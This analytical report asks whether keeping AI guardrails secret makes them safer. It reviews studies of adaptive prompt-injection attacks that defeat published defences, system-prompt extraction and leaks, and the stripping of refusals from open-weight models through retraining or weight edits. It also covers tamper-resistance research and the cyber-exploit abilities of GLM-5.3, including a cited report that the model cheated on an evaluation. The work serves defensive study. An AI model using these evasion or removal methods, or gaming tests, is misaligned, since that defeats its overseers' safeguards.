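Uber's researchers tested a guardrail they had built themselves, and results can be much worse when other people do the testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed around the particular defence. These succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. The paper also appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a major security conference.

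Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than a benchmark's stock attacks. Against two defences that add or rearrange instructions, the stock attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, and the adaptive ones more than 95 percent. Against a model that its developers had trained to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2 percent to 96 percent. Three of four separate filters failed more than 90 percent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of cases, while an automated search succeeded in 69 percent.

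Two of the defences depended on a secret, and both were meant to catch instructions that an outsider plants in material the model reads, such as an email. The first, Data Sentinel, gives a checking model a hidden key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the suspect text. If the model fails, the text has probably changed what it is doing, so the system flags the text. The key is about as good a secret as a guardrail can have, since it is arbitrary and the owner can change it at will. Keeping it secret didn't help, because Nasr and colleagues got past the defence in every case without needing the key. They redirected the model to a different task, which it performed about as accurately as an undefended model would have.

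The second, MELON, runs the model twice, once on the user's real request and once on a neutral task that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. If the model tries to use the same tools both times, something in the material it read is probably directing it. Here Nasr and colleagues did measure how much knowing the defence helped an attacker. An automated search beat MELON 76 percent of the time with no knowledge of it and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of the published paper and code.

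Secrecy made a real difference for MELON, which held in 24 percent of cases against an uninformed attacker and 5 percent against an informed one. But it failed about three times out of four even while secret, so it has a more basic problem than disclosure. The figures also come from one underlying model and one kind of search, so the 19-point gap is a poor guide to other defences.

Uber's guardrail may have held up so much better partly because its job is easier, since a travel assistant can turn away everything that isn't about travel. It also faced very different attackers. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all, and they deliberately didn't study how hard that was. Their automated attacks on the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a hosted service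 would normally keep private.

Their headline rates therefore can't show how much extra time or money an attacker needs when a guardrail is hidden. A hidden guardrail that takes a month to beat and an open one that takes an hour could both be reported as beaten over 90 percent of the time. The competition is more informative, because people succeeded in every case, even where they had limited information and feedback. Hiding the details delays serious attackers at best. Nasr and colleagues still see some use for filters because they stop unsophisticated and opportunistic attempts, which are also the attempts that a hidden rule is most likely to defeat.

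### Hosted and open models under the same attacks

If hiding a system made it much safer, we might expect hosted models to resist attacks better than open-weight ones. Hong and colleagues tested six models they could reach only through an interface and five they ran themselves. They used the same 16 attacks on both groups, with 100 harmful requests and no added defences.

| Share of harmful requests | Six models behind an interface | Five models run locally |
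|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to the plain request | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Harmful answer only after an attack reworded it | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Harmful answer to the plain request, but none after rewording | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Harmful answer under attack, overall | 26.5% | 36.8% |

The bottom row is the sum of the first two rows minus the third, apart from rounding, so the gap it shows is not by itself evidence for hiding models. The local models did worse overall mainly because they much more readily answered undisguised harmful requests. The attacks produced new harmful answers at nearly the same rate in both groups. Hong and colleagues put the difference at 0.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval that includes zero.

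The local models look better in the third row because attacks often disguise a request, and some of these models couldn't understand the disguised version. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2 percent of plain requests but only 24.8 percent of disguised ones. A more capable model might have understood and answered, so a low attack success rate can reflect weak comprehension.

None of this isolates the effect of secrecy. Hong and colleagues decline to attribute the differences to access, because the two groups also differ in size, safety training and the policies under which providers serve them. They also count DeepSeek-V3, which had the highest average failure rate of the six, as a "black-box" model because they used it through an interface, although anyone can download its weights. In the guardrail survey by Wang and colleagues, the same labels instead describe whether a guardrail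 needs access to the inside of the model it protects.

A bigger problem with using the table to argue about openness is that its 16 attacks use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they take no advantage of having the weights. Hong and colleagues also tried four attacks that require inner access, on the five local models only. Averaged by model, these succeeded about 42 percent of the time, against 37 percent for the ordinary attacks on the same models. But the pattern wasn't consistent, as inner access went with a much higher rate on Ministral-8B (48.3 against 24.8 percent) and a much lower one on Qwen3-8B (30.7 against 44.0). Since the methods differ as well as the access, even this comparison can't show how much seeing the weights helps an attacker. It also excludes attacks that alter the model, which require a copy of it.

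A better experiment would keep the model and its safeguards fixed and vary only what the attacker knows. Uber's appendix and the MELON test come close to that design, so they deserve more attention here than the larger comparison.

### How the rules get out

Any advantage from hiding a guardrail lasts only as long as the secret is kept. Staff can reveal a secret by mistake, as when the Planning Inspectorate left a working credential in a public repository. A list of blocked requests could be exposed the same way, and it would look less alarming to a passing reader than a password.

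Guardrail text shipped inside an installed program is also available to anyone who installs it. Part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, runs on the customer's machine. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, compared a prompt they obtained by questioning the assistant with a copy others had recovered from its software package. The wording differed, but the meaning was nearly the same.

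Users can also extract system prompts through the chat window. Zheng and colleagues report that an automated questioner recovered full or nearly full system prompts from all 41 commercial models it tried. In a separate test, telling a model not to reveal its prompt reduced the quality of the recovered text by only 6 percent. The count of 41 may be too high, because the researchers had no true prompt to compare against for most of these models and counted a success when repeated attempts produced similar text. A model that invents the same plausible instructions each time would pass that check. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that extraction works less well on longer and more structured prompts, and when the service hides part of its output.

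So many prompts have leaked that there are public collections of them. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four of these collections in June and July 2026 and obtained 407 files from 62 companies. Anthropic had published 31 of them. The other 376 were leaks or reconstructions, and the researchers couldn't confirm that each was complete or accurate.

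More than half of the 62 companies had at least one prompt with some protection against manipulation, and in most of those cases the only protection was an instruction to keep the prompt secret. Patsakis and colleagues conclude that such an instruction is not an effective boundary, since the files leaked anyway. The leaks support this conclusion, but they can't show how many similar instructions worked, because the collection contains only the prompts that got out.

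Anthropic's published prompts allow a partial check on the leaks. For five Claude models, Patsakis and colleagues had both a published prompt and a supposedly leaked one. In four pairs, between 76 and 94 percent of the published text's five-word sequences also appeared in the leaked file. In the fifth, only 38 percent did. The leaked versions averaged about 20,200 words, compared with 3,100 for the published ones. Most of the extra material was about tools, such as how to search the web or handle files. A rough automated classifier, which was right on 35 of 48 sample passages, labeled about 35 percent of the published text and 9 percent of the leaked text as safety policy.

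If the leaked files are broadly genuine, the published prompts already contain much of the safety policy, and the hidden remainder is largely operating instructions, which an attacker may still want. The travel company's system prompt might explain exactly how the assistant calls the booking system, and someone trying to misuse that connection would learn more from this than from a rule against rude jokes. Patsakis and colleagues therefore advise security testers to focus on tool calls and data handling as well as on what the model refuses to discuss.

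Outsiders can also learn a rule without seeing its text. If the travel assistant received 100 recognisable kinds of request, a customer could send one plain example of each and, by the end of the afternoon, have her own list of which kinds it allows and which it blocks. If the guardrail were as accurate as Uber's was on its test set, about four of her 100 entries would be wrong.

Her version would have the substance of the list but not the exact wording. Uber's attackers received the exact wording, and nobody has reported what they would have achieved with a reconstruction. Secrecy still helps if the attackers' advantage comes from matching the phrases that the classifier compares with each message, but if it comes from knowing which subjects the assistant accepts, she already has most of that advantage.

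The form of a refusal affects how quickly an attacker learns the rule behind it. Wang and colleagues note that a guardrail that explains its decisions may give attackers new openings. A refusal without an explanation reveals less, partly because the attacker can't tell whether the input classifier, the main model or the output check was responsible. But it also doesn't show honest customers how to rephrase a legitimate request. And some attackers don't need to infer the rule. The search that beat MELON 76 percent of the time did so without information about which defense was in place.

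### After the first leak

A leak does lasting damage when the owner can't replace what leaked. A simple model makes this easier to see. Let $T$ be the average time that a version of the secret lasts before it gets out, and $R$ the average time from then until the owner has a new version running. Over many rounds of leaking and replacement, secrecy is in force for a share

$$\frac{T}{T+R}$$

of the time.

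The travel company's guardrail, discussed earlier, lets through 10 percent of attacks while its rules are secret and 15 percent once they are known. If each version stays secret for 30 days and the company can replace exposed rules in one day, the long-run average is 10.2 percent, so the company keeps nearly all of the benefit of secrecy. If replacement takes 60 days, the average rises to 13.3 percent. If the company can never replace the rules, the rate stays at 15 percent after the first 30 days. These numbers are invented, and no published study measures how long guardrail rules usually stay secret. But the example shows why the speed of replacing rules can matter more than the effort put into hiding them.

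$R$ runs from the moment the secret gets out, even if the owner hasn't noticed. The Planning Inspectorate acted within minutes of the report, but its credential had already been public for 18 months. It is even harder to notice that a customer has inferred a rule, because the only trace is some ordinary-looking questions.

Uber can replace its lists fairly quickly because it distributes them as configuration, separately from the software that runs the classifier, so a new list doesn't require a new model. But developers first edit a copy of the current list, test it on three sets of examples, and have a person review it. The new list then runs silently beside the old one, and later takes over a limited share of traffic before going fully live. A company that skipped these steps after a leak would risk blocking legitimate requests or letting more attacks through.

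Speed also helps only if the new version differs from the old one in a way the attacker can't predict. Unlike a new password, a new allowed list has nearly everything in common with the old one, because the travel assistant still has to book flights and find hotels. The company can reword the entries, but it can't change what they are about without changing the product. This overlap matters because the allowed lists helped Uber's attackers most. Careful refinement had also made the list more accurate, and rewording it to surprise attackers could lose some of that accuracy.

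System prompts seem to have the same weakness, since an old copy would probably remain a fair guide to much of the next version. Across 12 dated releases of Anthropic's Sonnet models, Patsakis and colleagues found an average of 1,319 words added or deleted between consecutive published prompts. Recent published prompts run to about 3,000 words. Leaked Claude prompts appear to change more than ten times as much between versions, but Patsakis and colleagues treat that as a sign that the leaks are unreliable.

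Anyone with a copy of a leaked classifier can search it for weaknesses while the company trains a replacement. Some of the attacks they find may also work on the replacement if the company trains it on similar data. For refusal training in an open-weight model, the replacement period $R$ never ends, because old copies stay in circulation.

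## What happens when users can change the safeguard as well as read it?

People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards instead of searching for ways around them. The developer can't prevent this and usually won't find out. Two research teams have measured the effect, and both found that models can lose most of their refusals while keeping most of their abilities. These results don't depend on the developer publishing any rules, because people remove the safeguards by changing the weights directly.

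### Why the safeguards come off

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) groups safeguards into four kinds: keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, training it to refuse, filtering or monitoring its inputs and outputs, and controlling who may use it. A developer who publishes the weights can no longer control who uses the model and leaves filtering to whoever runs the copy.

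Someone who runs a private copy of a model can leave out the filter. Refusal training is part of the weights, so removing it requires altering the model. But that training changes how the model responds to requests and leaves most of its knowledge intact. Models learn chemistry, biology and programming from huge amounts of text, and developers generally want to keep that knowledge, since a medical student may need to ask how a toxin works. A user can undo the refusals by training the model further or editing its weights, without teaching it anything about the forbidden subject.

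Refusals can also weaken by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on harmless material made models less safe. If the travel company trained its model on old booking conversations, the model might become more likely to answer harmful requests unrelated to travel. The company might not notice, because its own tests would be about flights and hotels.

### How much the refusals were holding back

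A developer who wants to know what a malicious user could do with a published model has to test it with the safeguards removed. Dombrowski and colleagues built software to do this and tried it on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged in size from 500 million to 405 billion parameters.

The researchers measured each model's willingness and knowledge separately. To measure willingness, they counted how often the model complied when asked 1,111 openly dangerous questions, written by another AI model, about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. To measure knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts. They took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so they could measure its knowledge even if it would have refused to reply.

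They then multiplied the two results. If $a$ is the share of factual questions a model gets right and $c$ is the share of dangerous requests it complies with, its "effective dangerous capability" is $a \times c$. The safety gap is the difference between this score after removal and before it. When removal leaves $a$ unchanged, the gap is

$$a \times (c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}).$$

Removing the safeguards from the Llama models left their knowledge of biology almost unchanged. The smallest model answered about 55 percent of the questions correctly and the largest about 85 percent, with or without safeguards. Compliance with dangerous biology requests, however, rose from fewer than 5 percent of requests for most of the original models to up to 95 percent for the altered versions.

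The formula shows why the gap grows with capability. If removal raises compliance from 5 to 95 percent at every model size, the gap is 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the smallest Llama model and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the largest. Refusal training was the only thing keeping the score down, and the larger model has more knowledge to provide once that training is removed.

Developers who test only the version they release will miss this. The original Llama models all scored below 0.05, except for a 70-billion-parameter model that complied more readily than the others. The larger models knew more but also refused more reliably, so scores stayed roughly flat. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards off.

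The score is rough. Guessing among four options gets about a quarter of the answers right, so a model with no knowledge of the material that complied with every request would score 0.25. After a correction for guessing, knowledge of the material rises from about 40 percent in the smallest Llama model to about 80 percent in the largest, which suggests that the raw score understates how fast the gap grows. But Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score would be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used in their place. A good multiple-choice result also doesn't show that a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

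Removing the safeguards sometimes damaged the models. One of the study's two techniques made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller drops in larger models. The other had little effect on quality. A test of what an attacker gains therefore has to check that the altered model is still useful, and a later study counted an attack as successful only if it was.

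### Tampering with 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models against tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activity so that its safeguards stop working. The research organisation FAR.AI contributed to both this study and the previous one, so the two aren't fully independent.

The 21 models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had at most 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences against tampering or misuse. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering. Two involved further training on harmless data, as a company might do to adapt a model to its business. Six used harmful data, and one disturbed the model's internal activity while it was running.

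For each combination of model and method, the team ran 40 trials with different settings. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They then kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10 percent of the original model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

This limit on lost ability matters because heavy tampering can produce a model that complies with every request but is of little use. When the team looked only for the highest harmfulness, one Qwen model's general score fell from 59 to 18 percent. Anyone counting only refusals would have recorded that as a complete success for the attacker.

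Even with the limit in place, at least one tampering method worked on each of the 21 models. Every model's highest harmfulness score was above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One Mistral model scored 0.64 before tampering, so weak initial safeguards account for much of its final score of 0.90.

The added defences helped very little. The table below compares the undefended Llama model with two defended versions. CRL training is meant to disrupt the internal activity behind harmful answers, and TAR exposes the model to simulated attacks during training.

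| Version of the Llama model | General test score before tampering | Highest harmfulness after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| TAR | 0.18 | 0.76 |

TAR visibly lowered the harmfulness score, but 0.76 is still high. The defended model had also lost more than half of its general score before anyone attacked it. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of that loss, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. Few developers would release a model that had become so much worse.

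Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, producing 21 more defended versions. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' general scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet average harmfulness after malicious tampering was at least 0.70. Four others left that average within 0.04 of the undefended figure on two of the models.

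The defences did better against a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only a small part of the data was harmful. One defence, Booster, reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 after being tuned for this attack. Against the full-strength attack, no defence in that experiment, tuned or untuned, brought the score below 0.82.

A defence of this kind might protect a company that weakens its own model by accident. Training the undefended Llama model on harmless data gave an average harmfulness of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for the version with CRL. Both figures are the worst results the team could find, so an ordinary company would probably do less damage. A determined user is harder to stop, because nobody limits the number of attempts on a private copy and one success is enough.

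Larger models were no harder to alter. In a smaller set of trials, harmful training raised the harmfulness score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.86 and that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93, both higher than the same method had produced in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models. Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards based on refusal, so their results don't cover models whose developers kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The score is also higher for convincing answers, which can be wrong, so it is better evidence that a model has stopped refusing than that it is dangerous. The Safety Gap Toolkit is useful here because it measures knowledge separately.

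### How common are altered models?

Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 could now do it. He sells security services, so he has a reason to stress the danger, but the number of altered models has grown. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models altered with one common technique, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), which carries the NPR report of 31 May.

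In a later count, the publication Transformer found that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards (report of 11 November, cited in 何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). NPR counted models altered with a single technique, while Transformer counted several labels, including "uncensored", so the difference between their counts doesn't show that the total rose by 500 in two months.

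Hugging Face had over 2.9 million models in July, according to the research group AI Forensics, so about 0.2 percent of them had the labels that Transformer counted. This small share is a poor measure of the risk, because someone who wants an altered model needs only a single good one.

The counts are also a poor guide to how many different capabilities are on offer. One person can upload several versions of the same model, and the uploader chooses the label. Some altered models may still refuse a fair number of requests, or may have lost abilities, as the Qwen model did in the tampering tests. The uploader of one version of GLM-5.3, a powerful Chinese model, claimed that it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

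Download figures would be a better measure of demand, but they wouldn't measure harm either, because a download by a security company, a curious student or a criminal counts the same. Schwartz himself said that models without guardrails help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a counterterrorism centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, said police might use such a model to simulate terrorist attacks.

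The evidence of harm in WXXI News is anecdotal. Several X users said they had used altered models to make pornography. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. Alice's researchers found a cybercrime forum where someone recommended a guardrail-removal tool to a user who wanted AI to make scam calls. These reports show interest, and in the chat-room case a violent intention, but they don't establish that an altered model gave anyone help they couldn't have got elsewhere. People have also planned violence with popular chatbots whose guardrails were in place.

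Better figures will be hard to get because users run altered models on their own machines. A lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that little harm is happening. The 6,500 uploads also do little to show that a lot of harm is happening.

### What hosting platforms remove

Hosting platforms can make altered models harder to find. Hugging Face's rules, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, ban content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Hugging Face decides other machine-learning cases individually, and ConductAtlas notes that the relevant clause gives no criteria for these decisions.

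It is unclear whether these rules cover a general model that will write malicious code because someone has removed its refusals. The person who altered it may have intended it for research, and the model can also do harmless tasks such as writing recipes. 何 reports that in early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its developer had explicitly advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same developer, with labels such as "unrestricted", stayed up.

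That is only one case, but it suggests that the advertised purpose mattered more than the missing safeguard. GitHub, the code-sharing site, has a similar policy for some other harms. Its *Synthetic media and AI tools* policy bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, the use of AI to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. GitHub judges each project in context and may consider how its developers configured and marketed it. A rule based on purpose spares legitimate researchers, but an uploader can get round it by writing a blander description.

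The alternative is to ban every model without refusals. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, told Transformer that free release carries obvious risks and that Hugging Face should discuss its hosting policy, but he accepted that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thought the possible benefits too small to outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, suggested looking for a compromise that would let users customise a model without removing nearly all its safeguards.

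Even a strict ban would mainly affect people who hadn't yet downloaded a copy. Existing copies remain after a model is taken down, as they did with NHS England's code, and anyone who still has the original weights can alter them again. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told NPR that he was working to keep it available in case platforms took altered models down.

### GLM-5.3 and the ability to hack

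The models in the two research studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but GLM-5.3 is large and recent. Its developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), trained it to find software vulnerabilities by practising in controlled environments and released it in August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Baptista and Chen, two news reporters, wrote that Z.ai delayed the public release by about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users, but it can't check the identity of someone running a downloaded copy.

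Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model can build a complete exploit (a tool for a cyberattack) without human help, and that Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks didn't succeed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues judged that the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, but noted that defenders can use the same abilities.

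Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and benefits if customers and governments come to see open weights as dangerous, so its claims are worth checking against outside sources. An assessment published on 17 September by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as quoted by Fasano and colleagues, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI had earlier described the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, as mixed and found that they allowed help with developing exploits. The security firm Irregular later recorded successful multistage attacks by GLM-5.3 in its own evaluation, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). These outside findings support the claim that the model is capable, but the comparison with Claude's safeguards comes only from Anthropic.

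In a test using flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected defenders, succeeded in 56. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, also reports that in one trial the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, at a cost of $20.40. All these tests took place in isolated environments and measured what the models could do, not how people had used them.

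The 64 percent figure may not reflect a risk specific to open weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, the attacks behind it used only deceptive wording. Such attacks need no access to the weights, so their success reflects weak refusal training and could happen with a hosted model too.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic's researchers altered the weights of GLM-5.3. The original model refused plain harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did. The altered model refused only 6 percent of them, and the Flash version refused 14 percent. Kumari reports that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. These results match the pattern from the Safety Gap Toolkit, but in a model that can write working exploits.

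Tom's Hardware points out that running an altered copy of the full model at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, which rules out the $400 laptop. The $20.40 trial is a poor guide to the cost because it was based on Z.ai's prices for its hosted service, and someone with an altered copy would have to find their own machines. A criminal group with money could presumably get them, and the Flash version is smaller.

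Other open-weight models have been much less capable hackers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint American and British government evaluation of Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20 with their safeguards off. The article presented this as a sign that the alarm might exceed the threat. That was a fair reading of Kimi K3's results, but GLM-5.3's results a few weeks later weaken the case for applying it to open-weight models in general. They also show how quickly removing safeguards can become more dangerous, even when it gets no easier, because a would-be hacker gains far more from stripping the refusals from a model that can write a working exploit than from one that can't.

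### Hosted systems

A person can remove a safeguard by altering a model only if they control the copy that produces the answers. Publishing a hosted system's rules doesn't give anyone that control.

Anyone can train a private copy of Uber's open-weight classifier to allow every message, but that doesn't change what Uber's own copy blocks. The removal studies show that a safeguard can't be relied on once its user controls the weights. Publishing a hosted system's rules may help a stranger find a message that gets through, but these studies don't show that it would disable the rules.

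## Can a safeguard be made to last inside published weights?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all of it, so the developer has no secret key, and no safeguard inside the weights can strictly meet Kerckhoffs's principle. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can still try to increase the amount of retraining and data required.

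*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares testing these safeguards to certifying safes. One rating means that a safe will hold for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. More resistance is also only worth having up to a point, because an attacker with the resources for a large share of the original training could train an unrestricted model instead.

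Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove by training models to resist retraining, by making them lose their general ability when someone tampers with them, and by never teaching them dangerous material.

### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known early attempt to build such a safeguard. Its method, TAR, lowered a Llama model's general score by more than half in TamperBench.

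The developer begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then plays the attacker. A program simulates a short course of malicious retraining and measures how much of the dangerous ability has come back. It then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would recover less, and repeats this many times with different attacks. In symbols, TAR looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

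$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is a penalty that grows as the attack succeeds, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many attacks. The penalty $L_{\text{retain}}$ grows if the model gets worse at predicting harmless text or if its internal activity on that text changes. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between resistance to attack and usefulness.

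The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. An earlier method rewarded a model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the errors rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell, so an attacker could defeat the safeguard by continuing the attack. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded uncertainty, meaning predictions spread as evenly as possible across the candidate next words. During training, the model eventually stayed uncertain for the full length of the simulated attacks.

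They tested the result on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Guessing would score 25 percent. The table gives the biology results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. RMU is a simpler method that pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous text toward random values.

| Defence | Dangerous-topic score before retraining | Average after retraining | General knowledge before retraining |
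|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

RMU looked nearly as good as TAR until someone retrained the model. TAR also kept chemistry and cybersecurity scores close to guessing, but general knowledge scores fell by about 12 and 8 points respectively. After trying up to 26 variations of the attack, Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that attackers couldn't remove the safeguard even with hundreds of steps of retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. According to Qi and colleagues, an earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps and 28 variations.

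### What the later tests found

Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the published TAR model five times each, changing only the random element in the training. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45 percent. In the reruns, the best of the five runs for each attack scored above 60 percent, close to the undefended model's score.

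The formula for repeated attempts fits well here because separate training runs are independent. If one run in three succeeds, an attacker who makes five runs has an 87 percent chance of at least one success.

An average score across attacks can hide one that succeeds. Suppose that 25 of 26 attacks leave a model at the guessing rate of 25 percent and the other restores it to 70. The average is under 27 percent, which makes the safeguard look excellent, but an attacker would use the model that scored 70. Qi and colleagues also point out that 20 of the 28 biology attacks in the earlier version used the same method on the same data with different settings. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that one variation largely broke TAR, but they did not stress this in their main claims.

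TAR had also failed to remove the knowledge. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model only on text that the method was meant to leave alone, much of its score on the dangerous questions came back. That text didn't contain the knowledge, so the model must still have had it. An earlier release of the TAR model scored above 45 percent without retraining when the researchers changed the format of the questions and read its full answers. A newer release fixed that problem but refused too many harmless biology questions.

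Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, followed eleven models through an attack instead of testing them only at the start and the end. Every 100 steps, for 500 steps, they measured safety (the share of WMDP biology questions the model got wrong) and capability (its average on three general tests). Their overall score is the area under the product of the two:

$$\int_0^T \text{safety}(t)\times\text{capability}(t)\,dt.$$

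Multiplying the two stops a developer from earning a high score with a harmless but useless model. Averaging the product over the whole attack gives credit for delay. Suppose two models each start with a product of 0.5 and fall to 0.2, one at step 400 and the other at step 50. Their averages over 500 steps are 0.44 and 0.23, though a test at the end would rate them equal. The value of that delay depends on how much time and computing power the attacker needs for 350 more steps, which is often very little.

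TAR scored lowest, at 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. An undefended Llama model of the same size scored 0.316. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321, but each test had only 100 questions, so the 0.005 difference is too small to mean much.

TAR's average safety of 0.917 means that the model got about 8 percent of four-option questions right, when guessing would get 25 percent. A model that guessed on every test would have an overall score of roughly 0.19, higher than TAR's. The TAR model was probably failing to give usable answers at all, which fits the collapse that TamperBench recorded before any tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests had shown a much smaller loss.

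### Models that break when someone retrains them

A model that works on release but breaks if an attacker retrains it might be a good compromise. A method called SEAM aims for this, as Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

Retraining moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the model's errors on the new text. Let $g_h$ be the direction that most increases errors on harmful text and $g_o$ the direction that most increases errors on ordinary text. An attacker who takes a small step of size $\eta$ against $g_h$ changes the errors on ordinary text by about

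$$-\eta\;g_h\cdot g_o.$$

If the two directions roughly agree, this number is negative, and the attacker's step improves ordinary performance too. SEAM trains the model until the directions oppose each other, which makes the number positive, so each step toward harmful ability worsens ordinary performance. SEAM also trains the model away from harmful answers and toward refusals.

Unlike with a self-destructing machine, the attacker loses only a copy and can try another method on the original download. The arrangement also has no effect on someone who never retrains the model.

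*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested tampering that leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers manipulated either the instructions given to a model or its internal activity while it ran. They tested Qwen3.5-9B; SafeLM, a small model with safety built into its initial training; and a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard. Harmful answers increased substantially, and safeguards meant to withstand harmful retraining remained brittle. Kuo and colleagues likewise found that defences against retraining can fail in simpler ways.

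### Leaving the dangerous material out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to keep models from learning dangerous biology. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, removed documents from the training data and then trained models from scratch.

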